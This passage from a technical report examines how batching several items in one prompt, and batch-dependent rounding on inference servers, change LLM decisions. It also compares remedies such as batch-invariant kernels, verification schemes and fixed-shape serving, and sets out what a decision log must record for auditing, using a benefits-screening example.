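| Kept its slot and replaced its neighbours | Order and membership | 13.0% |
| Drew a new partition | Order, slot and membership | 14.9% |

Reordering the whole batch doesn't change its membership, so the effect of membership is 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1 points. Similarly, the effect of the slot is 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9 points. The remaining 10.9 points come from the order of the neighbours and from the interaction of slot and membership, which occurs when certain neighbours matter more in certain slots.

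The 9.3% in the first row understates the effect of order. Xie and Alanwar measured that condition in only five slots, including the first, which was unusually stable. Across the five models, 4.0% of decisions in the first slot changed, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in the other four. After reweighting the slots, Xie and Alanwar attribute about 69% of this model's flips to order, or roughly 10 of the 14.9 percentage points. That share includes the small amount of numerical noise, which changes in every condition.

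Order caused the most flips in all five models, accounting for 62% to 80% of those on harm and grading. Membership accounted for up to 14%. The membership effect passed the test that Xie and Alanwar had fixed in advance, but they later found that their measure gave the first slot too much weight, and the corrected result was borderline. A later experiment, in which every batch was judged in nine orders, gave firmer evidence of the effect for every model on both tasks.

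*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) also found that order matters. It tested models that score several documents in one prompt, where a cut-off then determines which documents to keep. Five models had almost the same ranking quality, but reordering the documents changed which ones were kept, with an overlap of only 0.66 to 0.84 between the old and new sets. Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Training the models to give a document the same score in different orders reduced the differences without lowering ranking quality.

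### Why a small influence flips many decisions

Xie and Alanwar explain the high flip rates with a threshold model. Each application has a hidden score, and the decision is APPROVE if the score is above a threshold. One part of the score belongs to the application and the other comes from its context. Let *D* be the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the context. If the scores follow a normal distribution and half of them lie above the threshold, the flip rate between two random contexts is

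arccos(1 − *D*)/π,

which is close to √(2*D*)/π when *D* is small. If the context contributes 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip. At 10%, 14.4% flip.

The square root appears because variance is an average of squares. If the context typically moves a score by a tenth of the overall spread, it contributes 0.1² = 1% of the variance. Applications within about a tenth of the spread from the threshold are at risk of flipping, and their number is proportional to 0.1, the square root of that 1% share. The loss of AUROC is roughly proportional to the variance itself, so it is still small when the flip rate is already large.

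The model predicted some results that Xie and Alanwar hadn't used to fit it. On harm and grading, between 24.5% and 49.9% of items received both possible decisions at least once across six batches, and the model's predictions of this share were off by 0.4 percentage points on average. With fifteen batches, the model underestimated the share by 1.8 points. That suggests context affects some items more than others, whereas in the model its influence is the same for all of them.

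### What voting leaves

An obvious remedy is to judge each batch several times and take a majority vote. BatchPrompt, a method from 2024, does this with the same items in different orders, or permutations. Xie and Alanwar tested the idea by judging every batch of two partitions in nine orders, then checking how often the majority decisions for the two partitions still differed:

| Orders in each vote | Share of the original flips that remained |
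|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

For Granite, the model with the highest flip rate on grading, judging the items in nine orders reduced the flip rate from 21.9% to 12.4% but took nine times as much compute.

Reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it, so voting over different orders can't remove the main effect of membership. Under the threshold model, 4.5% to 8.9% of decisions would still differ between partitions, no matter how many orders were used. A vote is also an inefficient way to average, because it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Even with no membership effect, a vote over nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of the flips.

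The office could also judge each item in several random batches and take the majority decision, which does average out the effect of which other items are in the batch. But the majority reflects the decision the model usually gives in a batch, which can differ from its decision on the same item alone. With one random batch, 10.9% to 19.8% of decisions on harm and grading differed from the single-item decisions. With the majority of fifteen batches, 8.4% to 17.8% still differed. Averaged over models and tasks, the disagreement fell from 16.0% to 12.6%, a reduction of only about a fifth.

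Some of the remaining difference arises because a model makes positive decisions at a different rate in batches. When Xie and Alanwar adjusted the cut-offs to equalize the share of positive decisions, the average disagreement fell to 10.4%, and the disagreement that remained depends on the individual item.

Judging each item alone removes the influence of the other items, but it doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority decision across fifteen batches agreed with the human label on more than half of the disputed items, and in one case on 83% of them.

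### Swapping the verdicts and the texts

Xie and Alanwar tested whether the effect comes from the earlier verdicts or the neighbours' texts. For each task, they placed each of 200 target items among 24 random neighbours, in the thirteenth slot and, separately, in the last. They stopped the model just before it wrote the target's verdict, changed either the earlier verdicts or the neighbours' texts, and measured the new probabilities for the target.

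On harm and grading, the earlier verdicts and the texts affected the target decisions by similar amounts. Replacing only the verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9% to 26%.

Replacing both at once changed between 9% and 22%, less than the sum of the two separate effects in every case. One reason may be that mismatched verdicts and texts disturb the model more than a consistent batch does. This makes the effect hard to divide between the channels.

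The content of the earlier verdicts also matters. When Xie and Alanwar lowered each earlier verdict by one level where possible, 8% to 54% of the target decisions changed. When they instead used the verdicts the model had given when judging each of the same neighbours alone, only 2% to 12% changed. So if the benefits model has just referred several applications that it would have approved on their own, those referrals could affect its decision on the next applicant.

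### Confident verdicts can change too

Xie and Alanwar give the example of a student who wrote, correctly, that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B graded the answer in several prompts:

| Prompt | Grade | Probability of that grade |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Correct | 0.97 |
| Random batch A | Partially correct | 1.00 |
| Random batch B | Partially correct | 0.85 |
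| Random batch C | Correct | 1.00 |

In batch A, the grade stayed the same when the researchers renamed the labels or reworded the instruction. Anyone who looked only at that prompt would have thought the grade was stable.

A wide margin protects a token against rounding because rounding moves the logits only slightly. Changing the other items in the prompt changes the input, which can move the logits much further. In Xie and Alanwar's tests on harm and grading, 6% to 21% of decisions flipped between partitions even for items the model judged with at least 90% confidence when it saw them alone. For less certain items, the range was 14% to 38%. An auditor therefore can't treat the margin in one prompt as evidence that the decision would be the same in another.

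### The case that batches of 25 to 100 are safe

Pipal and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion. They tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets that trained assistants had already labelled, all about content moderation. Each prompt contained 1 to 1,000 tweets, and the models answered up to four questions about each tweet, such as whether it was relevant and what position it expressed. For six of the eight models, accuracy at 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 points of the single-tweet result, and the token cost fell by more than 80%.

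Above that size, the results depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points. Two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points at the largest sizes, partly because many of their replies weren't in a usable format. Several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately as group size increased, possibly because seeing many tweets together made the boundaries between topics clearer.

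These results are compatible with Xie and Alanwar's. Pipal and colleagues measured accuracy, and a drop of 1 or 2 points can occur with a flip rate of 10% or more if the errors fall on different tweets. They also shuffled the tweets only once, so they never compared two random groupings of the same size. The flip rate could be lower than in Xie and Alanwar's tests, because the models were different and some questions may have been easier, as star ratings were. Pipal and colleagues published the raw outputs, so anyone could count how many labels changed between group sizes.

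Stable totals are enough for some purposes. A social scientist measuring the share of tweets that support a policy can accept changes in which tweets are misclassified, as long as the total doesn't shift. Pipal and colleagues point out that the loss from batching is smaller than the disagreement between their human coders.

### Screening research papers

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) reports how many individual decisions changed when models judged papers in groups. A systematic review collects all the research on a question, and screeners first decide from titles and abstracts which papers to include. Two models screened 6,642 papers for five such reviews in software engineering, first one at a time and then in groups of 20. Depending on the review, 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions changed, as did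 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

In one review of 2,048 papers, batching improved Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46. This score combines the share of relevant papers the model finds with the share of its selections that are relevant, giving more weight to the first. But of the 114 decisions that changed, 29 became correct and 85 became wrong. Most of the new errors were irrelevant papers the model now included, which the F2 score penalises lightly.

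The direction of the changes also varied. In the four reviews where fewer than 20% of papers were relevant, batching raised Llama's inclusion rate by 3.5 to 10.5 points. In the only balanced review, where 53% were relevant, it lowered the rate by 25.3 points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards including a middling share of the papers in each group. One balanced review is too little evidence to establish this pattern, but if a benefits model behaved this way, an applicant's chances would depend on how many strong applications were in the same prompt.

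Some of these changes may have other causes, since Hida and colleagues ran each condition only once. They report using temperature zero for both models, but Pipal and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini runs only at temperature 1, so random sampling may explain some of its changes. Llama's results look steadier. None of its 6,642 decisions changed when Hida and colleagues added a sentence to the batched prompts about how many papers to expect, which they take as a sign of low random noise. This is surprising, though, because the same sentence changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama's decisions when each prompt contained only one paper.

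### One item per prompt, with cached instructions

Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and using prefix caching for the shared instructions to recover most of the saving. Let *S* be the number of shared tokens, *L* the number of tokens in one application, *k* the number of applications in a batched prompt, and *c* the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal input price. In the benefits example, *S* = 900, *L* = 300 and *k* = 25, and we can assume *c* = 0.1:

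| Method | Cost per application, in full-price input tokens | Benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| One per prompt, no cache | *S* + *L* | 1,200 |
| One per prompt, cached instructions | *cS* + *L* | 390 |
| 25 per prompt, no cache | *S*/*k* + *L* | 336 |
| 25 per prompt, cached instructions | *cS*/*k* + *L* | 304 |

Judging each application separately with cached instructions costs 54 tokens more per applicant than an uncached batch, but 810 fewer than sending the full prompt each time. Separate judging costs less than the uncached batch if *c* is below 1/*k*, which is 4% here. An office that runs its own server can reuse the instructions with almost no extra computation, so its *c* is close to zero. The formulas leave out the reply tokens and the one-time cost of filling the cache.

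To use the cache, the office has to put all the shared text, including the request for a verdict, before the applicant's file. Xie and Alanwar's prompts put the request last and would need reordering. According to Xie and Alanwar, cached tokens cost at most a tenth of the input price on Anthropic's models and on OpenAI's from GPT-5.6 onwards. Commercial services also set a minimum length for cached text, which Xie and Alanwar say ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens on these models. The office's 900 tokens of instructions would be too short for some models.

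Another approach keeps the items in one prompt but changes the attention mask, the rule that determines which earlier tokens each token can use. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) describes a mask that stops questions from attending to each other. The method also numbers the token positions so that one question's place doesn't affect another, and the model answers all the questions in parallel. The aim is to give each answer the same probabilities it would have if the model had handled the question alone. Xie and Alanwar add that the model must compute each verdict without the others, and that an item's label must not depend on its slot. An office that uses a commercial service usually can't change the mask, so separate prompts are more practical.

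Xie and Alanwar accept that batching may be good enough when the instructions are short and the cases clear-cut, provided the operator measures how many decisions change. The office can measure this without labelled data by judging a sample of applications individually and in two random partitions, then comparing the decisions, with renamed labels as a baseline.

Separate prompts remove the other applicants' files from the model's input, but serving batches and prefix caching can still affect the rounding.

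## Making outputs independent of the batch, and what it costs

An operator can keep the serving batch from affecting a reply by fixing the order of additions, giving every pass the same shape, or letting the rounding vary and correcting any token that changes. More precise arithmetic and extra training make token changes rarer but don't rule them out. With any of these remedies, applications in the same prompt can still influence each other, and preventing that requires a separate prompt for each application.

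### Fixing the order of additions

In a batch-invariant kernel, the order of additions can depend on the request itself, for example on the length of a row, but not on the rest of the batch. Thinking Machines published a set of these kernels and explained how to keep the order fixed in each of the three main operations.

For RMSNorm, one core handles a token's whole list at every batch size. Some cores sit idle when there are fewer tokens than cores, but a small batch usually finishes quickly. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to compile one kernel configuration, with one tile size and one tensor-core instruction, and use it for every shape. Thinking Machines' version ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix library, with large slowdowns in very small batches.

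Attention is harder, because the kernel can't leave out split-KV. The batch-invariant version keeps the split but fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, a cache of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. The server also writes new keys and values into the cache before the kernel starts adding, so the boundary between cached and new tokens no longer affects the result.

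These kernels produced the 1,000 identical replies about Richard Feynman, and vLLM's version of them produced no flips in Kadadekar's 55 refusal cases. They keep every logit the same to the last bit, so even an exact tie is resolved the same way each time. The probabilities are also identical, so random sampling is repeatable if the software derives each request's random numbers from a seed and not from its place in the batch.

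Thinking Machines measured the slowdown by sending 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU, with replies of about 100 tokens. Standard vLLM finished in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42, still 62% longer than standard vLLM. Thinking Machines had not tried hard to optimise the code.

### The deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

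One setting turns on the beta mode in vLLM. It supports NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, some AMD Instinct GPUs and some Intel chips. vLLM also has a version for Huawei's Ascend chips that needs custom operators.

The tested models range from ERNIE-4.5-0.3B, with 0.3 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They include GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the least consistent text in Khatchadourian and Franco's financial tests. For models spread over several GPUs, the mode also fixes the order of the all-reduce step, unless the size of the data isn't a multiple of 16 bytes. In that case, the server may switch between two all-reduce methods as the batch size changes, but none of the tested models has this problem.

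The mode has not always worked as intended. In December 2025, Anyu Yang, Junbeom In and Xiaocong Zhang reported that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant under vLLM's first batch-invariance code. They did not test Qwen3-8B, the model named in the developers' claim, and the code has changed since. A blog post by monishver11, *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on L4 GPUs with the setting on but passed on other hardware. The test used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Neither report shows that the current version fails, but both give operators good reason to test the mode on their own models and chips.

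The benefits office would also want prefix caching, so that it can afford one application per prompt. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, a list of planned work, includes support for prefix caching and speculative decoding under "nice to have". The office should check that its version of vLLM supports prefix caching and batch invariance together before it budgets for both.

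A single new kernel can make outputs depend on the batch again. Bao and colleagues, who found batch dependence in 19 kernels written by language-model agents, built a tool that rejects such kernels. It searches the code for settings that depend on the batch, then runs the same item in different batches and compares the results bit by bit. In their tests, the share of batch-invariant kernels rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept about 92% of their speed gains. About one in twelve still failed, so an operator has to repeat the test after every software update.

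### How much the deterministic modes slow a server

vLLM's documentation warns of a performance cost but gives no figure. Zhao and colleagues tested version 0.25.0 on three very large models and found that the mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by up to 74%. In one test with 32 requests, a decode pass took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4, mostly because matrix multiplication was slower.

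SGLang, another open-source serving engine, has a similar mode. Gond and colleagues tested version 0.5.3rc0 with Llama-3.1-8B and found that the mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% when all the requests were available at the start. The delay was greater under live traffic because requests queue when a server slows down. The median time to complete a request rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests a second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18 requests a second.

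Gond and colleagues also tested the matrix kernel from Thinking Machines on a shape that Llama-3.1-8B uses. Its peak speed was 63% below that of cuBLAS, compared with the 20% loss that Thinking Machines reported. The kernel doesn't use split-K or some features of newer chips, so the gap depends on the matrix shape and the GPU. Both research groups were promoting alternatives to these kernels, but Thinking Machines' own timings also show a substantial slowdown.

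The deterministic mode applies to the whole server, so customers who don't need repeatable replies also pay for it. Gond and colleagues demonstrated this with a small batch on SGLang:

| Requests in progress | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 10 ordinary requests | 845 |
| 11 ordinary requests | 931 |
| 11 requests, one of which needs a repeatable reply | 415 |

When one request in a batch of 11 needs deterministic output, the other ten must also run through the slower kernels, because all 11 share each forward pass. Throughput is about 56% lower than with 11 ordinary requests.

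### Checking tokens after the server produces them

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues propose, leaves the fast kernels in place and checks their output. It relies on the fact that most kernels use the same reduction order whenever the batch shape is the same. If the office marks the benefit application as needing a repeatable reply, the server handles it like this:

1. It processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other people's prompts, so the first token of the reply is always the same.
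2. It produces the next tokens in ordinary batches, but doesn't release them yet.
3. After a set number of tokens, such as 64, it runs the model over all of them again in one pass of fixed size.
4. It compares the two versions. If they match, it releases the tokens. If they first differ at the 20th token, it keeps the first 19, takes the 20th from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there.
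5. It replaces the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass, so that small differences don't affect later tokens.

A 150-token reply needs about three checks if they all pass. Checking is much faster than decoding because the server already has the candidate tokens and can process them in parallel, as it does with a prompt.

Short windows use the chip inefficiently, but a single mismatch wastes more work when the window is long. In a test under live traffic, the server recomputed 6.8% of tokens with a window of 32 tokens and 46.4% with a window of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests in the same pass, for example eight requests with 32 tokens each.

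In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, about 2% fewer than the ordinary server. Even when every request needed a repeatable reply, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the eighth.

In Zhao and colleagues' test, however, LLM-42 was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request needed a repeatable reply. The server also rejected 18% of its own tokens on Qwen3-8B, 24% on Qwen3-32B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. These percentages include tokens that didn't flip, because after one flip the server discards every later token in the window. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a tiny rounding difference can make the router pick another expert, which changes the calculation far more than rounding alone. If so, LLM-42 is poorly suited to mixture-of-experts models.

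The prototype also pauses every request on the server during a check, including those that don't need one. It can't share a prefix cache between requests, so the office would have to process its 900 tokens of instructions again for every applicant.

### Checking only the narrow margins

At most steps, the margin is too wide for rounding to change the token, so much of LLM-42's verification is unnecessary. MarginGate, which Chu and colleagues developed, checks the margin after each step and runs a verifier only if the margin is below a threshold. If the verifier picks a different token, MarginGate uses that token and replaces the cached keys and values for that position.

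Chu and colleagues set the threshold for each model by trying several values on mathematics problems and keeping the lowest one at which every reply matched the reference. Most of the checking is needed to make the last few replies match. On Llama-3.1-8B, MarginGate checked 4% of steps at a threshold of 0.5, and 97.5% of replies matched. To make all of them match, it had to check 18.56% of steps.

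This table gives the results for all five models in batches of eight, on one type of GPU. The last three columns show the extra time compared with ordinary 16-bit decoding. The LayerCast method uses 32-bit arithmetic.

| Model | Steps MarginGate checked | MarginGate | LLM-42 | LayerCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.90% | +9.3% | +69.9% | +133.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.56% | +29.0% | +64.6% | +354.3% |
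| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.15% | +49.8% | +50.7% | +346.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.05% | +23.9% | +47.5% | +373.6% |
| DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.50% | +84.5% | +72.0% | +345.1% |

On DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MarginGate checked only half the steps but took longer than LLM-42, which checks all of them. One likely reason is that LLM-42 checks up to 64 tokens in one pass, so each check takes little time. The MarginGate prototype also has to restart generation after each correction, because it can't edit the cache directly in current serving software. A better implementation would avoid these restarts.

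The saving also depends on the task and the batch size. On ordinary conversations, MarginGate added 39% to Llama-3.1-8B's time and LLM-42 added 45%, so checking fewer steps saved little time. On the mathematics problems, MarginGate's overhead for this model rose from 29% in batches of eight to 74% in batches of 64.

MarginGate's guarantee is weaker than LLM-42's because it depends on the calibration tests. If rounding reverses a margin above the threshold, MarginGate outputs the wrong token without checking it. MarginGate also keeps the ordinary cached numbers wherever it makes no correction, so two runs with identical text may still have slightly different logits. An office that logs probabilities as well as text should expect small mismatches in the probabilities.

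### Giving every pass the same shape

Zhao and colleagues' system, CORUN, prevents the rounding differences by controlling the shape of each pass. The server processes each prompt alone and pads every decode batch to the same size, 256 in their tests. With split-KV turned off during decode and a fixed all-reduce order, a request gets the same result in any of the 256 batch positions.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this works if the kernels behave as described. A prompt that runs alone always leaves the same keys and values in the cache. If two runs enter a decode step in the same state, they get the same logits, pick the same token and enter the next step in the same state. The proof depends on the prompt always going through prefill in the same pieces. Prefix caching could change those pieces, because a partly cached prompt leaves fewer tokens to process.

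CORUN's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than vLLM's in batch-invariant mode, depending on the model and workload. In the test with 32 requests, a decode pass took 32.6 milliseconds with CORUN, 88.4 in the batch-invariant mode and 19.4 on the standard server. On one workload, CORUN was faster than the standard server because separating prompts from decoding let the software launch kernels faster.

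Light traffic is the main problem, because the server does the work for 256 requests even when only one is active. With one active request, CORUN was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the fixed size exceeded 64. Long prompts also delay the requests behind them, because the server processes prompts one at a time. When 256 requests arrived together, the server produced no further reply tokens for the first 30 seconds.

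Turning off split-KV reduces throughput by 15% to 41% when prompts vary widely in length, but only by 1% to 9% when their lengths are similar. An office that collects its applications during the day and runs them all overnight would avoid most of this slowdown, because its server would stay full and its prompts would be about the same length. Turning off split-KV would be a poor choice for a chatbot with unpredictable traffic.

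### Using 32-bit arithmetic

With 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding differences are usually too small to change which option scores higher. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that 32-bit arithmetic needs about twice the memory and computation of 16-bit arithmetic.

LayerCast, from Yuan and colleagues, reduces memory use by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation, but it doesn't save time. In tests by Chu and colleagues, generation took more than twice as long on the smallest model and about four and a half times as long on the others.

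Neither method guarantees identical text. Some answers still varied in Yuan and colleagues' 32-bit tests, although their set-ups also differed in hardware. 32-bit arithmetic may be enough in practice for a short classification, because there are few steps at which the chosen token could change. An operator can often turn it on without new kernels.

### Running one request at a time

A request that always runs alone has a batch size of one every time. If the server also splits the prompt the same way each time, and uses either no prefix cache or the same cached part, the tensor shapes stay the same. No token changed in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's control runs.

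Gond and colleagues reject running one request at a time because it wastes so much of the chip's capacity. But the benefits office produces only 150 tokens per decision, or 150 million tokens for a million decisions a year. At the prices in Verma's test, running the requests one at a time would cost about $1,200 a year, compared with $9 in batches.

A larger model or longer prompts would raise that figure, and the estimate leaves out idle time. Speed may also be a problem, since one chip would process roughly one application a second and take more than twelve days of continuous work to finish the million. An office with a small model and no urgent deadlines could still reasonably choose isolation over a complicated serving system, but a company that serves millions of chatbot users could not.

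### Training the model to have wider margins

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce the number of near-ties by changing the model's weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics and added a penalty for narrow margins to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + *λ* × max(0, *m* − margin).

Here *m* is the target margin and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. A step whose margin is above *m* adds no penalty. They set *m* to 1.5 for this model, twice the change in margin that 99.9% of steps stayed within.

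| Training | Token flips | Replies that differed in a batch of 32 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 197 | 53.8% | 35.9% |
| With a target margin of 1.5 | 128 | 38.1% | 33.1% |

The penalty reduced flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A smaller target margin of 0.375 lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance, but it reduced flips by only 10%.

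The remaining flips were no harder to trigger. The typical margin at a flip was 0.125 with or without the penalty, because training doesn't change how the chip rounds. The improvement also disappeared on programming problems, so a model trained this way on benefit applications might be no more stable on housing applications.

Trading accuracy for stability is hard to justify in an office that decides claims. At the stronger setting, the model would make more mistakes, and more than a third of its replies would still change with the batch. But the experiment used a very small model, and a larger one might lose less accuracy.

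### Other chips, software versions and numbers of GPUs

All the exact remedies work only if the hardware and software stay the same. Thinking Machines notes that the same code may give a different result on another GPU or another version of PyTorch, the library it runs on. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only for the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and parallel layout (how the model is divided among GPUs). If the office updates vLLM in February, it may be unable to reproduce January's decisions on the new version, even if both versions are batch-invariant.

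The parallel layout matters because each GPU adds up its own part of a sum before all-reduce combines the parts. For a sum of eight terms, two GPUs might each add four terms from left to right, while four GPUs would each add two. The additions are then grouped differently, so rounding may produce different totals.

Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, a method that Zhao and colleagues describe, avoids this by using one fixed binary tree for the whole sum:

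((*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*)) + ((*e* + *f*) + (*g* + *h*)).

With two GPUs, each computes half of the tree, and with four, each computes one pair. The additions are the same, so the total is identical to the last bit. An operator could then move a model from four GPUs to two without changing its replies, but the method doesn't ensure that a different type of chip rounds the same way.

### When another company runs the server

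An office that uses a model through a commercial service can't choose the kernels or the batch size, so it depends on what the provider promises. Beyond a seed setting, it would be useful for the provider to guarantee that other customers' traffic can't change a reply, and to say how long it will keep the same hardware and software available.

Some developers already use deterministic execution internally. Zhao and colleagues mention DeepSeek-V4 and list debugging, stability analysis and repeatable training as the uses. None of these uses commits the developer to giving customers repeatable outputs. Without a written commitment, an office that needs exact repeatability would have to run an open-weight model on a server it controls.

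### Comparing the remedies

The costs in this table come from different models, GPUs and workloads, so small differences between them mean little.

| Remedy | What stays the same | Measured cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Every logit | 24–36% less throughput on SGLang, up to 74% less on vLLM | Slows every request on the server |
| LLM-42 | Every token in the requests marked for checking | 48–72% more time if all requests need it | Can't share a prefix cache between requests |
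| MarginGate | Every token in the calibration tests | 9–85% more time | Misses any flip above the threshold |
| CORUN | Every logit | Decode pass 68% longer in one test | Wasteful in light traffic |
| 32-bit arithmetic with LayerCast | Most replies | 133–374% more time | Very narrow margins can still flip |
| One request at a time | Every logit, if the prompt is always split the same way | About 130 times the cost per output token | Very low capacity |
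| Training for wider margins | Nothing guaranteed | 1.3–2.9 points of accuracy | Helps only on text like the training data |

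## What a decision log must record

Even with batch-invariant kernels, an office can fail to reproduce a decision if it has lost the prompt, updated the software or changed the rule that turns a reply into an action. A decision log guards against this by keeping one entry, called a decision record, for each automated decision. The contents of that record determine how much the office can reconstruct later.

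### Four levels of replay

Suppose an applicant whose claim got REFER in January asks about it in June. Depending on what the office has kept, it could do up to four things:

| Level | What the office can do in June | Fields it needs, besides those in the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show | Show what the model received and returned | Exact prompt, raw reply, action, times |
| 2. Re-derive | Apply January's rules to the stored reply and check that they give REFER | Parser, thresholds and rules, with versions; human changes |
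| 3. Re-run | Run the same model on the same prompt under the same settings | Weights, tokenizer, decoding settings, software, hardware |
| 4. Reproduce | Get the same tokens and the same logits, to the last bit | A batch trace, or evidence that the server was batch-invariant |

Showing a decision or re-deriving it doesn't involve running the model, so batching can't affect either. Rerunning the model in a different batch can give a different answer, but only exact reproduction has to account for that.

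Verma similarly distinguishes a manifest from a replay bundle. A manifest describes the conditions of a run and supports an audit or a rerun. A replay bundle adds the prompts and outputs, the traces of requests, batches, caches and expert routing, the state of the random-number generator, and a copy of the software environment. Even a full bundle doesn't guarantee that a replay will match the original run, since an operation may be nondeterministic or the new hardware may not be equivalent, but it makes a mismatch much easier to diagnose.

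### The prompt and the reply

The office's software builds each prompt from a template, and the serving software then wraps it in a chat template, which marks where each message starts and ends. If the office stores only the applicant's file and the name of its own template, it will reconstruct a different prompt after either template is edited. The record needs the exact text after all templating. It should also include the token numbers, because the model receives only tokens, and a new version of the tokenizer may split the same text differently.

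A system that does searches or lookups should also store every document and tool result exactly as received, with its source and time, because the web page or database row may change before the replay.

The office should save the reply before any code trims or interprets it, along with the length limit and the reason the model stopped. Verma ran one 8-billion-parameter model on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the length limit. The model got 93.18% right with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 51.55% with a limit of 256, which cut off 59.2% of the replies. If a benefits reply is cut off before its last line, which gives the verdict, software with a cautious default might treat it as REFER. An auditor who couldn't see why the reply ended might mistake that REFER for a judgement about the applicant.

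### Re-deriving the action

The parser, the code that reads APPROVE or REFER from the reply, is part of the decision. In another test, Verma scored one set of saved replies with three rules for finding the answer, and the measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. In the benefits system, a parser that searches the whole reply for APPROVE would misread "I cannot APPROVE this without a payslip", while one that reads only the last line would not. The log must record the parser's version, any probability threshold that sends a case to a person, and the version of the rules that link a verdict to an action.

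The log must also record every change a person makes to a result, including who made it, when and why, and the result before and after. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built this into a tool that uses language models to find safety hazards in engineered systems. If a report fails the tool's automatic checks, the tool does not export it unless an engineer gives a written reason, which is copied word for word into the record of the run.

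Keeping all the files isn't enough if nobody can tell which belong together. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, tested this with QuantHarness, a system in which language-model agents write and test trading strategies. They gave a language model acting as auditor three views of 44 run records, with the same lookup budget for each:

| What the auditor received | Evidence it located exactly | Runs replayed |
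|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without the organisation | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The replay repeated the automatic checks and the simulated trading, but it reused the saved verdict of the model that had judged each strategy. It was therefore a re-derivation and did not test whether the judge would reach the same verdict again. The view in the middle row contained the same files, so its zero does not mean that information was missing. A human auditor with more time might have reconstructed some of the runs. The test also covered only one system, whose designers had chosen how it was organised.

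A related test by Mao and colleagues suggests a simple safeguard. In 14 runs, they replaced the strategy after the judge had approved it. The system caught all 14 swaps by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if any part of the file changes. With the comparison turned off, all 14 swaps went through. The benefits office could store a hash of the reply with the action to link the two.

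Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, used records to re-derive the decisions of software that picks a service to carry out a request. Each record listed the candidate services, whether each passed the policy rules, and how the software ranked them. Choosing the highest-ranked candidate that passed reproduced the original decision in all 10 cases. The records also contained the answers to all six questions that Chernov expected an auditor to ask, such as which alternatives the software had considered. An ordinary log of one proposal and one verdict contained the answers to only two.

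This check does not test whether the recorded policy results and rankings were correct, so if the software had wrongly failed a candidate, the record would reproduce the wrong decision. The records also left out the conditions at the time of the decision, identified the request only by a reference number, and mentioned policy versions only inside error messages. An office would make an equivalent mistake if it logged "rule failed" without the income figure the rule used.

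*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) argues that controlled processes don't need identical model outputs. It lets the model's work vary freely within a bounded step, but fixes the check for accepting the result in advance. Its record contains the accepted state before the step, the path the run took, the outcome of the check, and the accepted state afterwards. Two results count as equivalent if they match on everything that later steps use.

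The record Mandl and colleagues propose works well for software development, their main example, where two different pieces of code can pass the same tests. The benefits office has no comparable test for a verdict. APPROVE and REFER are both valid outputs, so either would pass a format check. Mandl and colleagues accept that another run may produce a different admissible result, and suggest comparing several runs or adding human review. From their record, the office could tell how it came to accept REFER, but not whether the same application would have got APPROVE if the server had been handling different requests at the time.

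### Re-running the model

To run the model again, the office needs to restore everything that affects the computation apart from the neighbours:

| Field | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A model can keep its name when its weights change |
| Tokenizer and chat-template versions | They determine the tokens the model receives |
| Number formats and quantization | They determine how the chip rounds |
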